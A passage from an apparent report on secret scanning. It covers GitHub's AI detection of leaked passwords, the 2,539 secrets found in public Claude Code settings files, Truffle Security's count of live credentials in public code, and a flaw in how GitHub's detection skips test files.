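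In an experiment with customers, the acceptance rate for alerts rose by 11.5%. This is evidence from real use, but acceptance is an indirect measure. GitHub itself warns that developers close alerts for many reasons, including that they have already replaced the password, accept the risk, or just want to get on with their work.

### What outsiders found in public code

Two companies that sell competing or related tools have looked for credentials that scanners miss. One of them, Apiiro, searched public copies of a settings file where Claude Code stores commands that a developer has permanently approved. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that these files contained 2,539 real secrets. Two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, missed most passwords typed into commands, for example after `PGPASSWORD=`, because they look for known formats or long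 random strings.

This gap is partly due to coverage, since a regex could easily look for `PGPASSWORD=` followed by text. It would also match harmless placeholders such as `PGPASSWORD=changeme`, which a model like GitHub's could then filter out.

Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, searched a large collection of public GitHub code and found 543,699 credentials that still worked. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* lists 51,067 MongoDB login strings among them, but only 260 of GitHub's own tokens. The difference is probably due partly to push protection, which by default blocks many access tokens but not database login strings, and partly to providers that cancel leaked tokens automatically. The collection dates from August 2025, before GitHub's new model, and half the live credentials had been public for more than two years.

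GitHub also deliberately leaves some files out. *What is an Application Card?* says that GitHub's AI detection may skip code files whose path contains "test", "mock" or "spec". This saves computing time and avoids alerts about invented passwords in test code. But it means a text pattern decides which files the model reads, and taken literally, that pattern would also skip `latest_config.py`, because "latest" contains "test".
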